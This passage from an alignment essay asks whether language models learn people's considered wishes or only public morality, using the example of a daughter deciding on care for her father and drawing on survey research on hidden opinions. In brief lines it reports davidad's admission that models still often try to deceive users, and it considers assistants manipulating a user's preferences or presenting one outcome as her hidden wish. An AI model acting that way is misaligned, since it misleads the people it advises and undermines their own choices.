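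Other commenters asked whether there is a single answer to find. One recognised the proposal as a one-person version of coherent extrapolated volition, the older idea that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Another listed many arguments against that idea, including that someone's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they come to trust it. If Joan had been exhausted when she talked to the friend who refused to take her mother in, she might have reached a different conclusion. A third thought that this need not ruin the proposal, because any of several things she might have wanted could serve her well enough. Another worry was that the instruction allows many reasonable-looking interpretations, some of them disastrous. Trott replied that further constraints could be added to the prompt, but he thought rigid ones would probably do more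 harm than good.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett made a more modest claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He was arguing with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long written about how hard it would be to specify what people value. In an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a building, and a genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then a leading model, didn't make such mistakes. When asked, it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. He thought it mattered that the model gave these judgments openly, since a system that understood human values but lied or stayed silent would be of little use. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes, and developers would still have to build a system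 that acted on the judgments.

Barnett was right about common sense, and models have improved a great deal since. But approval and desire agree when the question is whether to carry someone's mother out of a burning building. People say in public that they want her rescued, they want it in private, and they would still want it after a month's thought. A model that had learned only what people approve of would do as well on such questions as one that had learned what they want. Barnett sets his standard at the judgment of ordinary people and treats coherent extrapolated volition as something to hope for in an ideal world, so he doesn't need to separate approval from desire. The distinction is necessary in Joan's case because the approved answer, her private answer and her considered answer are all different.

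### Davidad's claim that models have learned what is good

Davidad makes the much more ambitious claim that recent models have grasped goodness itself. He places the change between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. In *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a conversation with the interviewer tutor vals, he describes how training might have caused it. In his account, the training text contains "a lot of crud" but also enough good material for a model to arrive at a fairly good explanation of what being good or wise means. This happens in pretraining, before anyone has rewarded the model. Developers then use models to write and refine new training text, which davidad thinks makes the good material count for more.

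Davidad contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It became extremely good at winning without reading anything or acquiring any morality. He regards human culture as a good starting point for a model but far from the best place it could end up. He also expects people who reflected for long enough to converge on the same idea of goodness, whatever path they took. If he is right about both, a model could reach people's considered wishes without first finding out what they privately want, and the disclosure gap would matter much less than it seems to.

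His opponent in *Dialogue*, Gabriel Alfour, rejects the premise. Alfour thinks human morality works only close to ordinary experience and fails badly outside it, which is why people still can't agree about embryo selection or how to respond to extreme concentrations of power. He finds models even more confused than people, and suspects their contradictory answers reflect the psychology of whoever is asking. He also says a model can learn how people understand goodness more easily than it can learn goodness itself, and that its failures become harder to notice as it gets better at meeting human expectations. Users might therefore be unable to tell a model that had learned public morality extremely well from one that had learned what is good.

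A reader of the exchange suggested testing whether a model repeats whatever the dominant culture calls good by checking whether its answers change with the culture its prompt evokes. The reader reported that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek moralised more about drug use when people asked in Russian. Comparing answers across cultures is the right sort of test, because davidad's goodness should not vary from place to place as conventional public morality does. But this report is an anecdote about superseded models, and a thoughtful adviser might also talk differently to Russians and Americans.

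Davidad's evidence is hard to examine. He says that existing benchmarks don't measure the quality he has in mind, and that people who have spent more than a thousand hours with models can judge a new one in about two hours. Vendrov wrote in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either the models have fooled someone who understands the risks of AI unusually well, which is a very bad sign, or davidad is right and the technical problem of alignment is more or less solved. A commenter there suggested instead that people grow fond of whatever they spend their time on and judge it too kindly, as economists do with capitalism. This explanation seems at least as likely as either of Vendrov's.

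Davidad admits that models still often try to deceive their users. He compares them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in the exam.

### Having a distinction and using it

The comparison with the student raises a difficulty for every version of the optimistic view. Psychologists distinguish explicit theory of mind, knowing that someone has a certain belief or desire, from applied theory of mind, using that knowledge to predict or judge what they do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that some people with clinical conditions can correctly identify what others believe but fail to use that knowledge to predict what those others will do. It tests models on the two abilities separately, as *SimpleToM* (2024) did with earlier models.

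*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) suggests that the difficulty lies in keeping track of what others know. The researchers gave models scenarios in which the right move depended on what the other players knew. Most models did far better when the text listed each player's knowledge than when they had to work it out from the events, although both versions contained the same information. Performance fell when the players' knowledge changed more often, but not when the researchers only added more events. Models that reason in writing before they act typically wrote out the list as part of that reasoning.

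These scenarios are about who knows what, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden wishes. But Joan could easily run into the same problem. If she asks a model whether everyone who writes "family is family" means it, it will probably say no and give several good reasons. Yet the same model may respond to a request for help getting the spare room ready for her father with only a list of grab rails and a rota, without addressing whether she wants him there.

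## Two views that reject considered wishes as the target

Arguments about whether a model can work out what Joan wants usually assume that her considered wish is worth finding. Some writers think AI systems should instead follow norms that people have agreed on publicly. Others doubt that there is any one thing Joan would want on reflection. If they are right, even a perfectly informed model would have nothing definite to find.

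### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences, even well-informed ones, are the wrong target for a general-purpose AI system. In a common kind of post-training, people compare two answers and pick the better one. They mostly judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would like to receive. So although developers describe the resulting model as satisfying human preferences, it has learned the standards for the role of an assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to make teaching those standards the stated aim. Each kind of system would have its own standards (a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road), and the people it affects would negotiate them.

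One of their reasons is that preferences often change without the person learning anything. If Joan changed her mind only because she found out what the nursing home costs, a model could aim at what she would want once she had the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. But people's preferences also drift, and people deliberately take up a new way of life or come to want only what their circumstances allow. After three years of looking after her father, Joan might no longer want the job she gave up for him. She might be no better informed than she was when she loved it, so telling a model to follow her informed preferences would not settle whether it should follow her earlier or her later ones.

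Another reason is that a decision like Joan's affects other people. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to show how an AI system should combine everyone's wishes. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, the AI system's do too, and the system prefers any outcome that everybody prefers. Then, if everyone also holds the same factual beliefs, it must rank each outcome *x* by a weighted sum:

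*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

Here *U*₁(*x*) measures how much the first person wants *x*, and *w*₁ is the weight that person gets. Suppose Joan's father would, on reflection, rather stay in his own house and have her come over every night. Out of ten, Joan gives the flat 8 and his house 3, while he gives the flat 5 and his house 9. With equal weights, the flat wins 13 to 12. If his wishes count one and a half times as much as hers, because it is his life, the house wins 16.5 to 15.5. Even if a model predicted both people's considered wishes perfectly, the weights would have to come from somewhere else.

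A norm can settle the conflict between Joan and her father without weighing their wishes against each other. In many places a man of sound mind decides where he lives, and nobody can require his daughter to nurse him there. Joan and her father can both appeal to that rule, a social worker can explain it to them, and anyone who thinks it unjust can campaign to change it. A model's private estimate of what Joan would want after more thought is much harder to contest.

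Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, build a general theory around this function of norms. They define a norm as behaviour that people encourage through a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval that holds even among strangers. Some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs, and others are implicit, like how close to stand to someone in conversation. Together they let people live side by side without first agreeing about what matters. Leibo and colleagues contrast this with coherent extrapolated volition, which they think treats moral disagreements as misunderstandings that enough knowledge and thought would clear up. In their view, some disagreements would remain even then, and an AI system built to serve humanity's true shared goal would probably impose one group's values on the rest.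 Nobody has observed a whole society reflect for long enough to show whether such disagreements would remain.

The disclosure gap matters much less on the norm-based view. A community's norms consist largely of what its members openly approve and disapprove of, so Joan's Facebook post is good evidence of them, whatever she felt when she wrote it. If a model has learned conventional public morality from millions of such posts, its training has largely succeeded.

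Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* makes a related case for optimism, arguing that to predict text, a model has to learn that a promise binds the speaker and that someone making an excuse accepts a standard but claims an exception to it. The essay concedes that models also pick up people's habits of bluffing and cutting corners, and that a system can imitate norms without being bound by them.

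Models may also learn the wrong things from watching people follow norms. *Reading the Room* (2026) argues that AI systems should follow the shared norms a community enforces as those norms change, but it found a marked tendency to over-imitate, or copy behaviour that no norm requires. From posts like Joan's, a model might learn that daughters take their fathers in, and also that they are required to announce it with a photograph of the spare room.

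### Norms that most people privately reject

The norm-based view looks weakest where people follow a norm they wish did not exist. Leibo and colleagues discuss such cases themselves. Under an authoritarian regime, a norm against talking politics can stop people from finding out how unpopular the regime is. Slaveholding societies thought slavery appropriate. Leibo and colleagues also cite research showing that women volunteer for dull but necessary tasks at work more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often. They conclude that what is appropriate does not neatly correspond to what is good. The rule in Joan's town about daughters with spare rooms may well be another example.

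Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a better answer to this than Leibo and colleagues, because their target is the standards people would accept in a fair negotiation, which may differ from the ones in force. But a negotiation can misrepresent people's private views, as a collection of Facebook posts can. Suppose the town where 600 of the 1,000 adults privately accept nursing homes holds a meeting to decide how AI systems should advise families, and each side speaks up at the same rate as it wrote in public. Nursing homes will lose, with 120 people speaking for them and 360 against, although they would win a secret ballot.

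A fair agreement therefore requires a way for people to say privately what they think. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which takes up the idea of standards for a role, discusses how communities with different ideas of a good life can have real authorship of the models that serve them. A public consultation that recorded only the 480 speakers would give this community's conformists most of the authorship.

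Where real negotiation would be too slow or expensive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This brings back much of the original difficulty, because public morality alone isn't enough to work out what the town would agree to if everyone spoke freely and knew the facts. A model would also need information about what people privately think and some information about how reflection would change their views. It would need less of this than it would to satisfy everyone's considered wishes, since people can agree on a rule for advisers while disagreeing about fathers, God and money.

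A model that follows an unpopular norm may also help sustain it. In Kuran's theory, people conform because they expect others to. If half the town asks an assistant about ageing parents, and it tells each of them that families take their parents in, it gives them another reason to expect others to follow the rule. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes the values by which people later judge it. A model could also lag behind when norms change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods capture people's preferences only as they were when developers collected the data. If the 600 spoke up in spring, a model trained the previous autumn could still recommend that families take their parents in.

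### A daughter who asks for advice

Joan's question is about her own life, so a rule for settling conflicts between strangers seems a poor answer to it. Leibo and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that what is appropriate between relatives and friends depends on the history of the particular people, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner. The town's rule about daughters does not account for Joan's history with her difficult father.

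Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by asking what a good assistant would do. Their good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants, or that what they wanted in one situation carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It understands that people's values can matter more than their immediate requests, leaves them room to change those values, and will not help them harm others.

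The norms for an adviser differ from the norms for a daughter. Joan's neighbours may believe that she should take her father in, but also that a social worker should not tell her to. If she asks for help with the spare room, a model that follows the norms for advisers might send a list of grab rails, but it would also ask whether she and her father have talked about living together. So the norm-based view does not justify repeating public morality to everyone who asks for advice. The public norms of good advice require attention to what Joan privately wants, and a model will break those norms if it can't tell her wishes from her neighbours' approval.

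This adviser can seem too reserved. If Joan is about to give up her job and will almost certainly regret it, a good friend would say so. *Position* (2026), which opposes aligning AI with aggregated human preferences, would at least require honesty over flattery, on the grounds that people want this when they reflect on the kind of AI they would like to meet. This argument appeals to considered wishes, but about how an adviser should behave rather than where fathers should live. It is probably easier to predict that Joan would want honest advice than that she would want the flat.

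### The fully informed self

The other challenge comes from philosophers who have tried to say exactly what considered wishes are. People can want things that would do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would be unhappy together. Anyone who thinks a person's good depends on their own attitudes needs a way to set such wishes aside. The usual way is to ask what the person would want with better information.

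The philosopher Peter Railton gave this idea its best-known form in 1986. On his full-information account, what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for itself, because the two are in different situations. For example, a fully informed Joan would have no use for a leaflet about Parkinson's disease, but she would want the actual Joan to read one.

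*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a version for a superintelligent AI. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where the results for different people agreed strongly enough.

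Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to go badly in places and named three measures of how badly. Spread is unpredictability. If Joan would choose the flat in some continuations of her life and the nursing home in others, her extrapolated wish has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would want her father out of the spare room if he were in it and back in if he were out. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to Joan as she is now. When there is too much spread and muddle, his AI leaves the problem alone, asks its programmers, or shuts down rather than guess.

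He also warned against using the idea in ordinary life, because people are bad at extrapolating their friends' wishes and too fond of interfering for a friend's own good. In his view, a helpful person should do only what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. By this standard, an adviser could tell Joan what the nights will be like, but could not overrule her on the grounds that a wiser Joan would choose differently.

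Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. Some facts about a life are hard to learn from a description. To compare ten years as her father's carer with ten years of Sunday visits, Joan might have to know what living each one is like. But living through one would change her before she lived the other. Sobel considered letting the idealised person live one life, forget it, live the next, and then regain all the memories. But it is unclear why someone with all those memories at once would judge any of the lives well. Sobel also worried that a vastly better-informed self might regard our actual lives roughly as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and wish us dead.

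Connie Rosati raised the related problem that what people can appreciate depends on their character, and nobody can be patient and restless at the same time. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits the demand for full information to the forms of life and personalities available to the person. This helps a little, since Joan need not know what it is like to be a Roman general. But she could still become a devoted carer or a woman who lives for her work, and each of those Joans would judge the other's life by her own standards.

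For many purposes we can ignore these difficulties. Joan can learn what a nursing home costs from a brochure, without living two lives or becoming a different person. The objections are most serious for large choices that shape a person, and taking in a father for his last years could be one.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks what determines which kind of reflection counts. Suppose a certain novel, containing no falsehoods, reliably turns altruists into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his idealised self has read the novel, egoism is right for him, and if not, altruism is. Full information doesn't decide the matter, because he already knows exactly what the novel would do but has no basis for deciding whether the effect is insight or brainwashing.

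He could choose a method of reflection using his present attitudes, but he may be torn about methods too, and those attitudes could be mistaken. Or he could use the method his idealised self would choose, but that is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Carlsmith concludes that people have to create their values partly by choosing, and can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers they are free to ignore.

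### The same three conversations in a different order

In the story so far, Joan talks to several people and comes to want the flat, where she would spend about five evenings a week. A toy model shows how easily she might have come to want something else. Suppose she first wants to spend one evening a week with her father, then talks to three people. The friend who refused to take her mother in recommends zero evenings, her father hopes for five, and the friend who did take her mother in recommends seven. Joan moves halfway towards any view within four evenings of her own, and cannot take seriously any view further away.

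If Joan talks to her father first, she moves from one evening to three. The view of the friend who took her mother in is now close enough to Joan's that she listens, and she moves to five. By then the friend who refused sounds callous, and Joan ignores her. But if the friend who refused speaks first, Joan drops to half an evening. Her father's hopes then sound like an attempt to make her feel guilty, the other friend sounds like a martyr, and Joan stays at half an evening.

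| Order of conversations | Evenings a week Joan ends up wanting |
|---|---|
| Father, friend who took her mother in, friend who refused | 5 |
| Father, friend who refused, friend who took her mother in | 1.5 |
| Friend who took her mother in, father, friend who refused | 1.5 |
| Friend who took her mother in, friend who refused, father | 0.5 |
| Friend who refused, then the others in either order | 0.5 |

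Each row contains the same information. More conversation does not make the endpoints converge either. If Joan goes through another round in the same order, the five becomes six and the half becomes a quarter.

One could object that Joan is reflecting badly, because a careful person would hear everyone out before changing her mind. If she does this and averages her own starting point with the three recommendations, she gets 3.25 evenings whatever order she hears them in. But that answer depends on counting everyone equally. If she counts her father twice, because he is the one who is ill, she gets 3.6. Averaging removes the effect of order, but Joan, or whoever designs her reflection, still has to choose the weights, which raises a narrower version of Carlsmith's question about methods.

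Experiments also suggest that people work out some preferences only when asked, and that the question affects the result. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same. The students chose between the bets and separately said how much each was worth to them. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

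The experimenters could have got such a student to favor either bet by changing the question, whichever one the student "really" preferred. Joan's answer might also change if one form asked her to choose between the flat and the nursing home and another asked how much she would pay for each. The experiment shows that a preference can depend on how the question is asked, but it gives little idea of how much Joan's would, because people have usually thought a good deal more about their fathers than about a 33% chance of $16, on which almost nobody has a settled opinion.

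Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this research and suggest that people judge the options by several separate values, then trade these off where they can, and then decide. They don't infer that people's preferences are arbitrary. Joan's views about her father's safety, her job and what makes a decent daughter might be quite steady, while the trade-off between them shifts with the question or her mood. A model could then be right about what she cares about but have no definite answer about what she would choose.

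### What can still be ruled out

The toy model also gives some support to using considered wishes. Joan ends up anywhere from half an evening to five, but never at the seven evenings in her Facebook post, so someone who couldn't predict her endpoint could still rule out the post. Carlsmith makes a similar concession. He doesn't know what his idealised selves would value, but he is confident that hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Yudkowsky built the same asymmetry into his proposal, which requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

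So the worry about public morality can still apply even if there is no single considered wish. A model that treats the town's rule as Joan's considered wish could be wrong however that wish is worked out. For a different woman, who starts at four evenings and has mostly devout friends, the rule might be one of the possible endpoints, and a model would have no grounds for ruling it out.

Another reply is that people form their considered wishes partly from conventional moral ideas. Joan can't think about her father for long without ideas like duty, selfishness and fairness, which she learned from other people. Yudkowsky includes the influence of others in the extrapolation, partly because it helps to make people kind, and says the result should not be the person someone would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell. A model that has learned conventional morality well therefore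 has part of what it needs to follow Joan's thinking.

But Joan inherits the bad norms along with the good ones. If she grew up hearing that it is selfish for a woman to love her job, she may give her job very little weight when she reflects, and feel that she has been honest with herself. Yudkowsky would include only the parts of her that she would want included, but if she has absorbed the lesson about selfishness deeply enough, she will want it included.

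A third possibility is to stop predicting the result and try to improve the thinking. *Legitimate Deliberation* proposes this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, or a variation on it. The post begins with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that, on learning it, she would adopt it. In symbols, for any probability *p* that Bob might assign to a claim *x*,

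*P*(Alice)(*x* | *P*(Bob)(*x*) = *p*) = *p*

People usually have reason to endorse their future opinions, since they will know more. But few of us would trust our memory a year from now of what we had for lunch yesterday, or our judgment about anything important when drunk or exhausted. And an AI system trying to maximise endorsement would probably win it in ways that nobody should accept. So the post aims at legitimacy, meaning the features of reasoning that people should endorse. Its candidates include valid arguments, credible assumptions, the absence of a predetermined conclusion, several independent arguments that agree, and a chance for the people concerned to object.

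For Joan, this would mean that she decides once she has slept and heard both friends, somebody asks her father, and nobody hides the fees. An AI system could help with all of this without knowing what she will decide. Deliberative polls, which survey citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue, apply the same idea to groups.

The list does not eliminate the problem of multiple endpoints because, as a commenter on the post objects, people also disagree about what makes reasoning legitimate, and different standards can lead to different conclusions. Some would say that Joan should give her father's hopes extra weight because he is the one who is ill, and others that she needs to be free of the pressure of those hopes. The commenter recommends taking steps that seem legitimate at the time, without demanding a guarantee. This advice is modest, but it rules out some routes, such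 as letting Joan decide at midnight after one conversation.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a test for AI systems that change people's preferences through interaction. It judges the whole course of events by how far the person supports it, given their preferences at the end. The test would catch an assistant that talked Joan into something she came to regret. But if Joan ends at five evenings, she will probably be grateful that she spoke to her father first, and if she ends at half an evening, she will probably be just as grateful to the friend who refused. As Carlsmith points out, even someone who has been brainwashed can endorse the brainwashing. Later approval therefore has to be combined with some standard for how the person got there.

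If several endpoints are open to Joan, a model can make the mistake of telling her that she really wants the flat, which is a different mistake from confusing approval and desire. The flat may be an excellent idea, and she might well come to want it, but the model would be presenting one possible result of her thinking as a hidden fact about her. She might believe it, take the flat, and sincerely say afterwards that the model had known her better than she did. It would be better for the model to tell her what the flat costs and what the nights will be like, and to suggest that she ask her father.

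## How far written text departs from what people privately hold

The worry that models learn public morality instead of people's wishes depends on people hiding much of what they think, mostly by saying what others approve of. The worry is weaker if most people say roughly what they think, or if their writing makes them seem more virtuous than they are on some subjects and angrier on others. In the second case, a model trained on that writing might misjudge people without mistaking public morality for their wishes. Social scientists were studying how people misreport their views long before language models existed.

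### Counting hidden opinions with a list

People who hide an opinion from their neighbours may hide it from an interviewer too. A list experiment lets researchers estimate how many people hold an opinion without finding out which ones do. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) illustrates the method with a survey about vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election. Interviewers read one group a list of four things that might have happened to them during the campaign, such as meeting a politician, and asked how many had happened, but not which. A second group heard the same list with a fifth item, "You received money from a party or politician."

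The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so both groups should average about the same number of the first four items. The difference between their averages is therefore an estimate of the share of people to whom the fifth item applies:

share = average count with the long list − average count with the short list

The first group averaged 1.73 items and the second 1.93, which suggests that about 20% of Kenyans had received money. Respondents reveal that they received money only if they answer "five", since an answer such as "three" doesn't show which items they counted.

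For a third group, the fifth item was that they had voted for a party or politician because of money. This group averaged 1.96 items, which gives an estimate of 23%. Each estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the difference between this one and the lower estimate for receiving any money means very little.

The main weakness of list experiments is imprecision. Only half the sample hears the sensitive item, and the other items add noise to their answers. In a typical survey of 2,000 people, the margin of error is about two points for a direct question and eight for a list experiment. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 2,000 people, the list experiment gives the more accurate estimate only if the direct question is wrong by more than about four points.

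Researchers can reduce the noise by also asking everyone the direct question. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2014), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, count everyone who admits to the behaviour and use the list only to estimate how common it is among those who deny it. If 40% admit to it and the estimate from the list is 10% among the rest, the total is 40% plus a tenth of 60%, or 46%. This works only if nobody falsely admits to the behaviour.

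The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the extra item doesn't affect how they count the others. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, tested these assumptions on data from five published articles and found that they failed in most of the applications. Carelessness alone can distort the results, because people who pick a number at random will average half an item more when the list is one item longer. If 10% of people hold a view and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 18%, and a researcher may conclude that many people were hiding the view. Blair and colleagues are more confident in the method, because 160 of the 166 experiments they could check passed a test for whether the extra item changed the other answers. But that test would not necessarily detect careless answers.

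### How much people hide in surveys

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments from 92 papers, covering three decades up to the end of 2017, and compared each with people's answers to direct questions. The table gives the averages for the topics with the most evidence. A positive number means people claimed something more often when asked directly than the list experiments suggest was true. Some sentences in the original article misstated these figures, and the numbers here match the corrections in *Errata*.

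| Topic | Direct answers minus list estimate, in points | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Involvement in vote buying | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Having voted | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
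| Prejudice about sexual orientation | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |

People's stated views differ most from their private ones when an honest answer might get them in trouble with the police, which is the kind of case Kuran's theory of preference falsification was built for. Blair and colleagues had expected people to hide prejudice as well, but on average people seem to have reported it about as readily when asked directly as in list experiments, which conceal individual answers. An average difference near zero can still result from errors in opposite directions. In one American survey from 1994, people apparently understated prejudice by about ten points on policy questions and overstated it by about ten on questions such as whether they would mind a black family moving in next door.

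These figures are evidence against the idea that most people routinely lie about their views. They don't show that the bias is zero, since list experiments are too noisy to detect small effects. Blair and colleagues conclude only that average biases of 10 or 15 points can be ruled out in most cases. The average was 3.5 points across the 196 experiments where researchers expected people to deny something disapproved, and 12 points across the 68 where they expected people to claim something approved. Joan's post is of the second kind, but nearly a third of those 68 experiments are about authoritarian regimes, so the larger figure is a poor guide to family life in a democracy.

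A gap of a few points can also mean that a large share of a minority is hiding. Using a different method based on several related questions, An and Liu estimated that about 29% of non-heterosexual people in one American survey described themselves as heterosexual. If one person in ten in a survey were not heterosexual, concealment at that rate would change the total by only three points. Someone trying to learn what members of the minority want could not ignore that error, even if it is small enough to ignore in a study of public opinion.

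People may also be much more candid in surveys than in ordinary writing. According to Blair and colleagues, people shade their answers only if they have somebody in mind, think that person could learn or guess the answer, think that person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An anonymous questionnaire is designed to remove the second condition. Joan's Facebook post meets all four, because her aunt will read it under Joan's name, has firm views about daughters, and can make family holidays unpleasant for her. The survey figures therefore probably understate how much people hide in signed public writing.

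List experiments also miss self-deception, since people who wrongly believe that they treat everyone alike will not count the item about prejudice.

### Saudi men and women's jobs

The public impression of what people think can be very misleading even when they answer surveys honestly. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. The men attended in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and each knew about half of his group. They answered an anonymous survey on their phones, seated so that nobody could see anyone else's screen.

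Of these men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then asked them to guess how many of the others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest answer. The average guess was 63%, and nearly three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed half the men the true figure for their session. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32% chose the job service, compared with 23.5% of those who had not. When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, 16% of the men who had seen the figure said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men. Six percent of the men who had seen the figure had wives who had interviewed for such a job, compared with 1% of the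 others. For wives employed outside the home, the shares were 9% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The men apparently gave the researchers their real opinion, not just a modern-sounding answer. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. Asked directly, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and a list experiment, which conceals each man's answer, put the figure at 80%. In a further survey, many men said that they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those men misjudged other men's views by far the most.

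Silence of this kind may be a bigger problem than lying for a model that learns from text. The study did not cover what Saudi men write, but if supporters seldom raise the subject, their writing will show little of their support. Their conduct would not reveal it either, since only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife working outside the home. A model that inferred the men's opinions from how their families lived would predict that nearly all of them disapproved.

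Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a community privately dislike a norm but wrongly believe that the others support it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, which discusses machines that learn norms from what people say, warns that pluralistic ignorance is hard to detect because people are afraid to speak. The Saudi study suggests that an anonymous survey can sometimes detect it quite easily, but a model trained only on public text has no such survey data to learn from.

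The 87% is weaker evidence about the men's wishes than it first appears. A man can agree that women "should be allowed to" work while hoping that his own wife will stay at home. Even among those who had seen the true figure, 68% did not sign their wives up. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of male and female students in Riyadh, which largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's work but found markedly different patterns on questions about its effects on the family. Some of the men who changed their behaviour may also have been persuaded by their neighbours' approval rather than acting on an opinion they already held. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't ask for the men's opinions again afterwards, but the effect was about the same size among men who had supported women's work from the start.

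### A few people write most of it

A collection of posts gives more weight to people who write more, whereas a survey counts each person once. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that the most active 10% of users produce over 90% of online political content. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, puts their share of political tweets at roughly 97%. At 97%, the average user in the most active tenth writes about 290 times as many political tweets as the average user in the rest.

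Unequal posting can distort text badly even if nobody hides their views. Suppose the most active tenth of users write 97% of posts, and 20% of them hold some view, compared with 80% of everyone else. Then 74% of people hold the view, but it appears in only 22% of posts. Copying makes the distortion worse by multiplying a few people's words. In *The voice of few, the opinions of many*, a study of fake news about COVID-19 on Twitter, 14% of the users who spread it created content, while the other 86% mostly repeated what others had said.

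Heavy writers seem to be more extreme than everyone else. The Guild of Scientific Troubadours' blog post *social media makes you weird* (2024) quotes a review by Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Van Bavel, who compare social media to a funhouse mirror. According to the review, 3% of active accounts are toxic, but they produce a third of all content. Online norms therefore tend to be more extreme than offline ones, and readers misjudge what others think. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found the same mistake in three studies with 1,090 Americans, who consistently and substantially overestimated how many users post harmful content.

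The pessimists are right that public text is a poor measure of public opinion, but the reason doesn't quite support their argument. The people who write most of the political posts are not the conformists in Joan's town. A model that treated them as typical of the public would overestimate how hostile and certain people are, not how dutiful they are.

### Anger on the page

Public writing may also exaggerate what its authors feel. The psychologist William Brady asked Twitter users, soon after they posted, how outraged they were, then asked other people to judge that outrage from the posts. The readers inferred more outrage than the users had reported, and readers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated the outrage more.

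Either the authors had written more angrily than they felt, or the readers had seen anger that wasn't there. If the authors exaggerated, the text itself is misleading, and a model trained on it will learn from the exaggeration. If the readers misjudged the posts, a model could in principle read them more accurately than they did. In comments that Nordot published, Brady said that exaggeration did not seem to explain the whole effect, but that the study wasn't designed to separate the two explanations. The authors' own reports could also be biased, since people may not like to admit they were furious about a stranger's tweet.

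Written text may exaggerate what people privately hold. The review *Morality in the anthropocene* reports that tweets with moral and emotional language are more likely to be shared than neutral ones, and concludes that moral content is overabundant online. People seem to adapt to this. In an earlier study by Brady and colleagues, described in Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*, the users who learned to express more outrage over time were mostly politically moderate.

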